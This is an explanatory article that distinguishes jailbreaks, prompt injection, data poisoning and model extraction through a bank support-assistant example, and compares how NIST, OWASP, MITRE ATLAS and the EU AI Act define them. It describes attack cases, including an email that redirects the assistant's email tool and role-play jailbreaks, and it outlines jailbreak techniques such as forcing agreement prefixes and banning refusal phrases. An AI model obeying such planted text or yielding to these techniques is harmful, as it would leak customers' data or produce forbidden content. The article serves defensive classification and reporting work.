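# Telling apart jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction

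## What the four attacks act on, and three questions that separate them

Jailbreaking, prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction are four kinds of attack on software built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. A jailbreak is input meant to make a model produce what its restrictions forbid. Prompt injection exploits the way an application mixes untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the company that built the application. Data poisoning tampers with the data a developer uses to train a model. Model extraction recovers a model's parameters, architecture or behaviour by querying it. All four belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way learned systems work, which excludes ordinary computer crime such as stealing a password to the server that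 hosts the model.

People often use these names interchangeably, even in official writing. On 30 August 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two blog posts that discussed prompt injection. Martin R, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, described it as a user writing input that makes the model behave in an unintended way, which would cover most jailbreaks too. David C, in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, was more concerned with an attacker who never talks to the system but hides text in something it will read. These are different attackers with different victims. Telling the attacks apart requires knowing which part of the system each one touches, so this section describes the parts first.

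### A customer's question, from training to email

In David C's example, a bank's assistant answers customers' questions about their money. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an instruction hidden in the reference field. When she asks whether she is spending more this month, the model reads through her transactions, including the hidden instruction, and sends her money to the attacker.

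From here on, the running example is a similar system, a bank's support assistant that answers customers, searches a store of the bank's documents, and can read and send email. Suppose a customer asks it why she paid a fee to use her card in Lisbon, and wants the full terms by email.

The answer depends mostly on training that happened long before she typed anything. In pre-training, a developer runs a vast amount of text through the model, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After pre-training, the model will continue any text, whether or not the developer wants it to. The developer therefore trains it further on good answers that people have written and on people's judgements of which of several answers is better. This later stage includes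 safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with forging a passport.

A bank would rarely do all this itself. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The bank in this example licenses a finished model and then fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further, on transcripts of its past support chats. The bank inherits any problems from the earlier stages and can add mistakes of its own.

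When the customer's question arrives, the bank's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context starts with the system prompt, in which the bank's developers tell the assistant to be brief, discuss only the bank's products and never reveal one customer's details to another. The customer's message follows. The software also searches the document store for passages about foreign card fees and adds the best matches, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then uses the context to produce an answer, one token at a time.

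The model cannot send the email itself, so it writes a request in a set format that names the email tool, the address and the message. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result back into the context, which the model reads before its next step. A system that runs in this loop is called an agent. If the customer had asked about an email she sent last week, the text of that email would have entered the context the same way.

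None of this changes the weights. When she closes the chat, the model is exactly what it was before she opened it.

### Instructions and data arrive as one stream of text

The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message, the fee document and the email as a single sequence of tokens, not as the separate boxes a diagram would show. *Chat templates*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". The developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and a template turns the list into that sequence, usually with special markers where one role stops and the next begins.

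*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes instructions, which a model should execute, from data, which it should process. The bank's rule about privacy is an instruction. A stranger's email is data to be summarised or searched, even if it contains a command. But a standard model represents each token by the same list of numbers, its embedding, whichever role the token plays. The word "send" has the same embedding in the system prompt as in the stranger's email, so the model has to work out from the surrounding text whether to obey it.

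Database programmers faced a similar problem decades ago with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. They solved it with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the user's text separately, so the database can never run that text as a command. In the NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C warns security staff not to expect the same solution for prompt injection. A language model only predicts the next token, so it lacks the distinction between commands and contents that a defence can enforce in a database.

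Developers try to teach models the difference. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a chain of command that gives each instruction a level of authority, and OpenAI's researchers train models to follow such a ranking. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it is compatible with everything above it. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between these levels while a second model generated new attacks. Its average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, a large gain that still leaves a failure rate of nearly 12%. A parameterised query doesn't have this kind of failure rate because it doesn't depend on the database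 classifying each input correctly.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates why the ranking sometimes fails even though the markers show who wrote what. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was always the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening in which they had relabelled everything as the user's words. Style had more effect than the label, and passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning at 85% on average and as user text at only 2%.

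The gardening conversation is one case on one small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. For the bank, this means an email that reads like a customer's request can gain some of a customer's authority, however the software labels it.

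There is also a mathematical argument that the problem goes deeper than insufficient training. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an ideal observer who looks at one of the model's internal representations and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest error rate any observer can reach is

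P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 when they do not overlap at all and 0 when they are identical. At a TV of 0.9 even the ideal observer is wrong 5% of the time, and the error vanishes only if there is no overlap whatever. For embeddings the overlap is certain, since instructions and data share words like "you" and "help". For the deeper layers, where the model has had the surrounding text to work with, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. They add that a finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour across the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content. So the argument does not show that every model must fall to every attack. It shows that nothing in the standard design guarantees safety.

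The argument does not apply to some other designs. Pant and colleagues list separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which parts of the input can influence which computations, and an external program that decides whether a tool may run. Zverev and colleagues tried a milder change. They rotate the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount, so that "send" in an email no longer has the same embedding as "send" in the system prompt. This lowered the average success rate on one standard set of injection attacks from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the model still has to learn to treat data differently from instructions.

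The harm to the bank depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only produce text, a confused model says something embarrassing. If it can call tools, the worst possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, according to David C's 2025 post. For this bank, that means an attacker could control its email.

The single stream explains prompt injection better than it explains the other attacks, which is a first clue for telling them apart. Poisoning acts through the weights, and extraction needs only the model's answers. A jailbreak can succeed against a model with no system prompt and no documents, because the refusals it must overcome are in the weights.

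### When, with what, and what for

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For attacks on language models, the type of system is already settled. The attacker's knowledge, such as whether they have seen the weights, affects how hard the attack is but seldom what it is called. The name therefore depends almost entirely on three questions: at what stage the attack happens, what the attacker can do, and what the attacker wants to achieve.

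One question is whether the attacker acts while the model is being trained or while it is in use. An attacker who acts during training changes the model itself, so every later customer gets the changed version, while one who acts during use works on the model as it stands. The answer depends on when the tampering happens, which may be long before the harm. For example, a poisoned model can cause harm months later, when a customer is using it, but the poisoning still happened in training.

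What does the attacker control? Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities for generative systems, and at the bank each has an obvious holder:

- Training data control is the ability to insert or alter samples in the training data. Any customer whose chats end up among the fine-tuning transcripts has a little of it.
- Model control is the ability to change the weights, for instance through a fine-tuning service or because the weights are openly available. The bank's supplier has it, and so does any bank engineer with the right login.
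- Query access is the ability to send the model input and receive its output. Every customer has this.
- Resource control is the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that the model will take in while running. Anyone who can send the bank an email has it.

Resource control is easy to overlook in a design review because nobody at the bank decided to grant it. The designers' list of the assistant's users doesn't include the stranger with an email account.

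One question is what the attacker wants. In clear cases, a jailbreak is meant to produce forbidden output, prompt injection to control the application, data poisoning to make a lasting change to the model's behaviour, and model extraction to copy the model. NIST classifies attackers' goals differently. An availability breakdown keeps other people from timely use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform incorrectly in a way that serves the attacker. A privacy compromise gains access to restricted information. Misuse enablement, which NIST adds for generative systems, gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

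The two lists match only roughly. Forbidden output counts as misuse. A copy of the model counts as a privacy compromise because this field uses "privacy" for what the rest of computer security calls "confidentiality", and extends it to secrets about the model. Control of the application is normally an integrity violation, but an attacker who uses it to send out a bank statement also compromises privacy, and one who uses it to stall the assistant also attacks availability. Lasting changed behaviour fits worst, because it describes how long an effect persists, and a poisoned model could serve any of several goals. In an incident report, it is safer to record the concrete aim first and then add NIST's category.

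### One clean case of each

A customer asks an assistant how to forge proof of address, and it refuses because of its safety training. He then wraps the request in elaborate role-play, and the assistant complies. This is a jailbreak because he typed every word himself and got text that the model's restrictions forbid, without involving anyone else's account or email.

A stranger with no account sends an email to the bank's support address. Part of the email tells the assistant to forward a customer's correspondence to an outside address. Later, the assistant reads the email while helping that customer, treats the planted text as an instruction and calls its email tool. This is prompt injection, and it is called indirect because a third party supplied the text through content the model reads. The customer is the victim here, whereas in the jailbreak she would have been the suspect.

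Data poisoning takes longer. A fraudster learns that the bank fine-tunes its model on old support chats, so they open several accounts and hold conversations that repeatedly give a false telephone number as the line for reporting a lost card. After the bank trains on the transcripts, the assistant gives the false number to honest customers, and it will keep doing so after the fraudster has closed every account. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of NIST slides, puts the share of data needed to induce failures at about 0.001%, which would be ten documents in a million. The fraudster could also poison public training data instead of the bank's chats. Some public training sets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy domains on such a list and replace what the pages say.

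In the last case, model extraction, a rival firm opens an account and uses a script to ask the assistant questions around the clock. It trains its own model on the answers until the two behave alike. The assistant never says anything it shouldn't, and each exchange, read alone, looks like an ordinary customer being helped. According to the research that Vassilev and colleagues review, this method can't produce an exact copy, so the attacker can realistically get only a model that performs about as well, or particular facts about the original. One team recovered the size of an internal layer, and most of the detail of another, from commercial language models that it could only query.

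| Attack | Case at the bank | When does the attacker act? | What does the attacker control? (NIST capability) | What does the attacker want? (NIST goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A customer uses role-play to get forgery instructions | In use | The user's messages (query access) | Forbidden output (misuse) |
| Prompt injection | A stranger's email makes the assistant forward a customer's correspondence | In use | Content the model reads (resource control) | Control of the application (integrity, and here privacy) |
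| Data poisoning | Planted support chats teach the model a false telephone number | In training | Training data (training data control) | Lasting changed behaviour (integrity) |
| Model extraction | A rival trains an imitation on the assistant's recorded answers | In use | The user's messages (query access) | A copy of the model (privacy) |

Only the third question, what the attacker wants, has a different answer in every row. Jailbreaks and model extraction have the same timing and capability, so only the aim separates them. The weights are the only item on NIST's list that no row mentions. That item applies to a related attack called model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers directly with the model or its training process.

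### Why real cases are harder

The table looks tidier than practice because each case was chosen to give a different set of answers. The four names also classify attacks by different features. "Data poisoning" and "prompt injection" mostly describe how the attacker gets in, respectively through the training data and through untrusted text that ends up beside trusted instructions. "Jailbreak" describes the result the attacker intended, which is to defeat a restriction. "Model extraction" requires both a particular result and a particular method, so someone who copies the weights from an unlocked server has obtained the model by ordinary theft, not by model extraction.

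The same event can be described by both the attacker's way in and the result. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an attacker who poisons training data so that a chosen phrase, typed later by anyone, works as a universal jailbreak. Both terms apply, because "poisoning" describes how the attacker got in and "jailbreak" describes what the phrase does. Likewise, a stranger's email could make the bank's assistant write something its safety training forbids, and an accurate incident report would then need one term for the email and another for the output. Some disputes remain, above all over whether a jailbreak that a user types directly is also a prompt injection, a question on which the frameworks' definitions differ.

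## Looking up the terms in NIST, OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and EU law

The frameworks' definitions differ partly because their publishers wrote them for different purposes. NIST published a taxonomy of attacks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes a ranked list of application risks, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The EU's AI Act is a law whose article on cybersecurity includes a short list of attacks. All four include data poisoning. Jailbreaking has a glossary entry in NIST's taxonomy and a numbered entry in MITRE's catalogue, but OWASP's list has no separate heading for it and the Act's article doesn't mention it.

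### What each document is for

Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST's taxonomy to give later standards and practice guides a common language. Following it is voluntary, and they offer its definitions as a starting point, not a complete list. Anyone looking up a term needs the taxonomy's glossary and its index, which gives most attacks an identifier beginning with NISTAML. Half of the index covers predictive AI, such as a model that labels card payments as honest or fraudulent, and the other half covers generative AI, which includes the bank's assistant.

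Each half groups attacks by the attacker's goal, so an attack that can serve several goals appears several times. Prompt injection has the same identifier, NISTAML.018, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so the identifier doesn't show the attacker's goal. Model poisoning, by contrast, has three identifiers: NISTAML.011 for attacks on availability, .026 for attacks on integrity and .051 for attacks through the supply chain.

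OWASP (2026) wrote its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* for people who build and secure software, and it includes attack scenarios and practical fixes. Hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and OWASP tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents. Some of the risks on the list aren't attacks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third and misinformation seventh. A model can produce misinformation without an attacker, for example by getting a fee wrong. Excessive agency is a design fault that gives an assistant more tools or permissions than is safe. A developer deciding what to fix first has little need for a separate heading for every kind of hostile prompt.

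MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is now in release 2026.07. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of the ways attackers break into ordinary computer networks. Both separate tactics (an attacker's immediate aims) from techniques (the actions that serve those aims). ATLAS has 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, persistence and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). Its techniques include ordinary steps such as phishing and opening accounts. Many of the descriptions begin with "Adversaries may" and then list possible actions, so the entries overlap. ATLAS therefore suits an analyst logging every step of an intrusion better than someone who has to choose the one correct name for an attack.

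In NIST's terms, the stranger's email that made the bank's assistant forward a customer's correspondence is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), and the goal is a privacy compromise. A developer using OWASP's list would record prompt injection (LLM01:2026) and probably also excessive agency (LLM03:2026), because the assistant could send a customer's letters to an outside address. In ATLAS, the attack starts with indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), followed by AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) when the assistant calls its email tool. These records are compatible, though they share no identifiers.

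### Five terms, three sets of definitions

The table below compares NIST's March 2025 taxonomy with OWASP's 2026 list and ATLAS release 2026.07. The definitions are shortened. The OWASP identifiers come from HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, and the wording for OWASP's first entry follows the paraphrase in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

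| Term | NIST AI 100-2e2025 | OWASP Top 10, 2026 | MITRE ATLAS 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A prompting attack by the system's own user, meant to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. Glossary only: **no identifier** | **No entry of its own** | Getting a model to bypass its safety behaviour or guardrails, by prompting it or by altering it. AML.T0054 |
| Prompt injection | An attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. NISTAML.018; indirect, NISTAML.015 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. LLM01:2026 | Malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways. AML.T0051; direct .000, indirect .001, triggered .002 |
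| Data poisoning | A poisoning attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. NISTAML.013 | One entry covers data and model poisoning. LLM05:2026 | Manipulating training or fine-tuning data to influence the resulting model. AML.T0020 |
| Backdoor | Poisoning that makes a model do what the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern. NISTAML.023 | **No entry of its own** | **No entry for the backdoor itself.** Nearest: Insert Backdoor Trigger, AML.T0043.004, for predictive AI only |
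| Model extraction | A privacy attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters. NISTAML.031, in the predictive half of the index only | **No entry of its own.** Nearest: Unbounded Consumption, LLM06:2026 | Querying a private model repeatedly to build a working copy. AML.T0024.002 |

NIST and MITRE ATLAS define a jailbreak differently, both in the method and in who carries it out. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues classes it as a direct prompting attack, which the system's primary user carries out by sending queries. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* also includes changing the model's weights or removing its safety mechanisms. Training a downloaded open-weights model until it stops refusing requests is therefore a jailbreak in ATLAS, but NIST's glossary has a separate term for it, fine-tuning circumvention.

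If a stranger's email gets the bank's assistant to write forgery instructions, NIST's definition does not count this as a jailbreak, because the stranger is not the system's user. MITRE ATLAS sets no condition on who supplies the prompt. It also treats a jailbreak as a possible step towards something else, such as using an agent's tools, whereas NIST's definition concerns only restrictions on a model's output.

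NIST has no identifier for jailbreaks. An analyst who needs one will look in the index under misuse (NISTAML.04), where the only attack listed is prompt injection (NISTAML.018). That identifier doesn't fit because a jailbreak, unlike prompt injection, doesn't need a trusted prompt to exploit. It is safer to cite the glossary for the attack and NISTAML.04 for the goal.

NIST defines prompt injection by its mechanism. The MITRE entry and Infosecurity Magazine's paraphrase of OWASP define it by its effect, a model acting in a way that nobody intended. This definition is broader and would include most jailbreaks. The paraphrase also counts input from a legitimate user. Under that wording, a customer who accidentally derails the assistant by pasting a strangely worded letter into the chat has caused a prompt injection. NIST's definition would exclude this case because it requires an attack.

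ATLAS divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms. MITRE added the triggered form in November 2025, mainly with agents in mind. In this form, the planted text takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's system. At the bank, an email containing the planted text could sit unread until an employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's complaints. The word "trigger" is also used for backdoors, but this attack doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the email removes the problem.

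All three frameworks place data poisoning at the training stage, but they distinguish it from model poisoning differently. NIST (Vassilev et al.) separates the two by whether the attacker controls the data or the model. OWASP puts both under one heading. MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, AML.T0018.000, covers both direct changes to the weights and training on poisoned data, so it overlaps with AML.T0020. The fraudster who planted a false telephone number in the bank's support chats fits both entries, but AML.T0020 is more informative because the fraudster tampered only with the data.

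AML.T0020 also covers tampering with labels and feedback. If the bank trains on customers' ratings of the assistant's answers, a group of accounts that rate wrong answers highly could poison the model without writing any false text. MITRE also uses "poisoning" in *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), where it refers to content that an agent retrieves at run time and involves no training.

Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), a technique that MITRE added in July 2026, fits none of the five terms well. Some model files include the chat template that assembles the conversation. An attacker who edits the template can add hidden instructions to every later conversation or change which instructions take precedence, all without changing the weights. The effect looks like prompt injection but lasts like poisoning, and MITRE classes the technique as manipulation of the model. Comparing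 only the weights with the supplier's originals would miss the attack, so a bank that licenses a finished model should also check the template in the file.

NIST defines a backdoor pattern as the change to an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, and backdoor poisoning as the attack that makes the model respond to that pattern. Vassilev and colleagues note that the pattern can also be called a "trojan". MITRE's *Insert Backdoor Trigger* covers only putting the trigger into an input, and ATLAS lists it only for predictive AI. To record a backdoor in a language model, an analyst has to cite how it got in. This can be through poisoned training data (AML.T0020, whose description mentions backdoors), direct tampering with the weights (AML.T0018.000), or a component added to the model's architecture (AML.T0018.001).

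With model extraction, the two definitions hardly overlap. NIST's glossary entry covers obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters, while MITRE's *Extract AI Model* covers obtaining a working copy. The rival who trained a model on the bank assistant's answers meets MITRE's definition but may not know any of the original's parameters. Researchers who recovered the size of an internal layer from commercial models did what NIST describes, without obtaining a copy. An incident report should cite the definition that matches what the attacker obtained. Vassilev and colleagues discuss extraction from language models too, but they index the attack only under predictive AI, so anyone searching only the generative AI half will miss it.

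ATLAS lists copying the weights from an unsecured server under a different entry, Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025). The resulting harm has its own entry, AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004), and can occur with or without model extraction.

### OWASP's numbers change with each edition

An OWASP number is a rank, so it can change with each new edition. The list has had three main editions, dated 2023, 2025 and 2026.

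| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Poisoning | LLM03, Training Data Poisoning | LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning |
| Supply chain | LLM05 | LLM03 | LLM04 |
| Output handling | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |
| Model theft | LLM10, Model Theft | LLM10, within Unbounded Consumption | No entry of its own; Unbounded Consumption is LLM06 |

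Poisoning has moved down one place in the OWASP list with each new edition, while its scope has grown. The 2023 entry, listed as LLM03 in *OWASP Top 10 Risks to Secure LLM Applications*, covered only training data. The 2025 edition added model poisoning, according to SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that the 2026 edition also includes the subversion of fine-tuning. A 2024 assessment that cites LLM03 for poisoned training data was correct when it was written, but LLM03 refers to supply chain risks in the 2025 list and excessive agency in the 2026 list.

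LLM05 is just as unreliable. Depending on the year of the list, a ticket at the bank that reads "LLM05 resolved" could mean that someone vetted the model's supplier, made the software check the assistant's output before using it, or screened the support chats for planted text. The order reflects OWASP's view of applications in general, so poisoning's fall from third to fifth doesn't mean it has become less dangerous to a bank that trains on its customers' chats.

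Model theft had its own entry, LLM10, in OWASP's 2023 list. SecureLayer7 reports that OWASP merged it into other material for 2025, and a separate SecureLayer7 guide places it under LLM10:2025, Unbounded Consumption. The number is the same, but the entry now covers excessive use of a model, which can run up costs or slow the service for other users. The merger makes some sense for developers, because a rival extracting a model with constant automated queries is also a heavy user, and a cap on queries hinders both problems. But someone searching the 2025 or 2026 headings for "theft" or "extraction" will find neither.

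The old list is also easy to reach by accident. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the project's earlier page on OWASP's main site is still online as an archive of the 2023 edition and directs readers elsewhere for current material. Someone who copies a number from the archived page without noticing the date will be two editions behind.

ATLAS, by contrast, keeps its numbers but changes their names and descriptions. AML.T0020 is now called Training Data Poisoning, but MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, a page in its companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, gives the same number an older name and description. The older description concentrates on hidden weaknesses that a backdoor trigger activates later, while the July 2026 ATLAS description also covers biased behaviour, targeted errors and a general loss of quality. The planted telephone number needs no trigger, so it fits the newer description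 better. An ATLAS citation without its release can therefore mislead, though less badly than an OWASP number without its year.

### Which attacks Article 15(5) of the AI Act names

The AI Act sets different duties for different uses of AI, and Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires these systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It then gives a list of problems that technical measures must address where appropriate:

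- data poisoning, which is manipulation of the training data set
- model poisoning, which is manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs meant to make a model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The paragraph names four kinds of attack, since model flaws are not attacks. It defines model poisoning more narrowly than NIST, which also includes interference with the training process itself. The bank's licensed model is a good example of a pre-trained component, because the bank trains it further on support chats. The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a stop sign with small changes that make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign.

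The paragraph doesn't mention jailbreaks, prompt injection, backdoors or model extraction by name, but that doesn't mean a provider may ignore them. It begins with a general duty, and the words "shall include" before the list of measures leave room for others. If a stranger's email redirects a high-risk assistant, an unauthorised third party has altered its outputs, so the general duty appears to cover indirect prompt injection. The list covers backdoors that arrive through poisoned data or a poisoned component. Model extraction fits most naturally under confidentiality attacks.

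Jailbreaks are harder to place because Article 15(5) does not make clear whether it covers them. The customer who uses role-play to get forgery instructions has an account and the bank's permission to use the chat. A lawyer could argue that this permission covers questions about banking but not the removal of restrictions, so he is unauthorised for this purpose. Another could argue that he isn't a third party. His prompts might still fall under the phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", if giving a forbidden answer counts as a mistake.

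Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine this kind of mismatch between legal terms and those of machine-learning research. They find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and want their analysis to inform the technical standards and benchmarks that will support Article 15. Until such standards define the terms, a compliance document should quote the Act's words and put the technical name beside them. The quotation should come from the article's numbered paragraphs, because the plain-language summary above them on the Commission's page is marked as not legally binding.

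The duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, after the 2026 amendment it starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Guides written before the amendment give August 2026 and August 2027. An assistant that only explains card fees would probably fall outside Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. If the bank also let it assess loan applicants, Article 15 would apply to that use from December 2027.

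### Choosing a definition and citing it

Which terms to use depends mostly on what the record is for. When colleagues disagree about what an attack is, NIST's definitions are the best place to start, because they often depend on facts an investigator can check, such as whether the attacker was the system's user or controlled its training data. ATLAS suits a log of what the attacker did, especially one the bank will compare with other organisations' logs. OWASP's headings suit a list of risks that developers have to work through. A document for a regulator needs the Act's terms.

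A report should take a term's definition and identifier from the same framework. If it defines a jailbreak in NIST's words but cites AML.T0054, the two won't match, because the ATLAS entry includes retrained weights and NIST's definition excludes them. The OWASP guide maps its 2026 risks to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. The mapping helps readers find related entries, but those entries can still cover different things.

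Each citation also needs an edition. For OWASP, this is the year after the colon, as in LLM05:2026, and for ATLAS it is the release number. A NIST citation should include the publication number, AI 100-2e2025, and the attacker's goal, since one identifier can appear under several goals. NIST's publication page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is worth checking before relying on an identifier, because a notice there, dated June 2025, reports an error on page x, where the index begins and model extraction's number appears.

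For the planted support chats, a full entry could read: "Data poisoning (NIST AI 100-2e2025, NISTAML.013; goal: integrity). Technique: AML.T0020, ATLAS 2026.07. Risk: LLM05:2026." For the customer's role-play, the NIST part would read: "Jailbreak (NIST AI 100-2e2025, glossary; no attack identifier; goal: misuse, NISTAML.04)." The entry states that there is no attack identifier so that the next person doesn't think someone forgot it and add the one for prompt injection.

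## Telling a jailbreak from a prompt injection

In both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, someone writes text that makes a language model do something its developers did not want, so the two can look the same in a chat log. "Jailbreaking" is the older term, and it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions from a phone before it meant talking a chatbot out of its refusals. "Prompt injection" dates from September 2022 and originally referred to a fault in applications.

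### Where "prompt injection" came from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 failing to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so even when the prompt included a warning that the passage might contain such a trick.

A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He pointed out that developers built on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever the user typed. Programmers had once built database queries the same way, which made SQL injection possible. He hoped for a similar fix, a model that took instructions and data through separate inputs. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already had separate inputs and was still vulnerable to the attack.

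Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added a note to his original post saying that separate inputs for instructions and data were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current design of language models.

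Willison takes credit only for naming prompt injection. According to *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (Schulhoff, 2024), the company Preamble probably found the flaw before Goodside but did not publicise it at first, and Kai Greshake discovered the indirect form. Goodside's examples were direct, with the hostile text in the user's own input, so the term covered direct attacks from the start.

In his post, Sander Schulhoff mostly describes how he changed his mind about the two terms. He had run HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking language models, and needed definitions for the paper about it. He read hundreds of papers and posts, which contradicted one another, and settled on what looked like the consensus. Prompt injection meant tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking was the special case where the bad thing broke a company's terms of service. He then followed an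 argument on X about an attack that used invisible text. Willison rejected the definition that one participant had taken from the security company Lakera. He later said that the HackAPrompt paper was wrong too, and Schulhoff agreed with him.

His new explanation used a single request, for a threat against the US president, in two settings. On a website that recommends books, a user types the request into the box meant for a description of the user's personality. This is prompt injection because the request overrides the developer's instruction to recommend a book. In a plain chatbot with no system prompt, the same request has no developer instruction to override. Only safety training can block it, and getting past that training is a jailbreak.

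Willison (2024; collected in *Prompt injection*, 2025) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defined prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert safety filters built into the model itself. He insisted that an attack is not prompt injection unless it involves this joining. He also doubted that he could still correct the usage.

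Some corrections made the definition of jailbreaking too narrow. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), a later version of Schulhoff's post, describes jailbreaking as an attack on a model "without any developer instructions". By that definition, nobody could jailbreak the bank's assistant, because it always has a system prompt. In the original post, Schulhoff left out the system prompt only to keep the example simple.

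### Where the SQL analogy fails

Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection helps explain how the attack gets in, but it is a poor guide to fixing it. A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, as David C of the NCSC warned, so every defence has to add the distinction between instructions and data from outside the model.

An SQL injection typically needs database syntax, such as a quotation mark that ends the data early, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in his CV for the recruiter's system to approve him for interview. There are endless ways to phrase that instruction, so no list of banned phrases can catch them all.

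David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks the risk will remain. At the bank, the assistant is the deputy. It can send email from the bank's systems and the stranger can't, so the stranger writes to the assistant. The comparison is useful in a design review because it focuses attention on what the assistant has permission to do.

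Neither comparison helps with jailbreaks. A database has no refusals to get around, since it runs any valid command from an account with the right permissions.

### How a jailbreak gets past safety training

Vassilev and colleagues sort hand-written jailbreaks into two groups, according to the weakness in safety training that each exploits.

One group of jailbreaks exploits competing objectives. Training teaches a model to follow instructions and play along with a user's scenario, but also to refuse some requests, and these jailbreaks make the two conflict. The customer who asked for forgery instructions as part of a role-play did this, because the model could not both stay in character and refuse. Other attackers require the answer to begin with an agreement, which makes a refusal less likely to follow, or forbid the usual phrases of refusal. Some ask for a casual style, because models tend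 to word their refusals formally.

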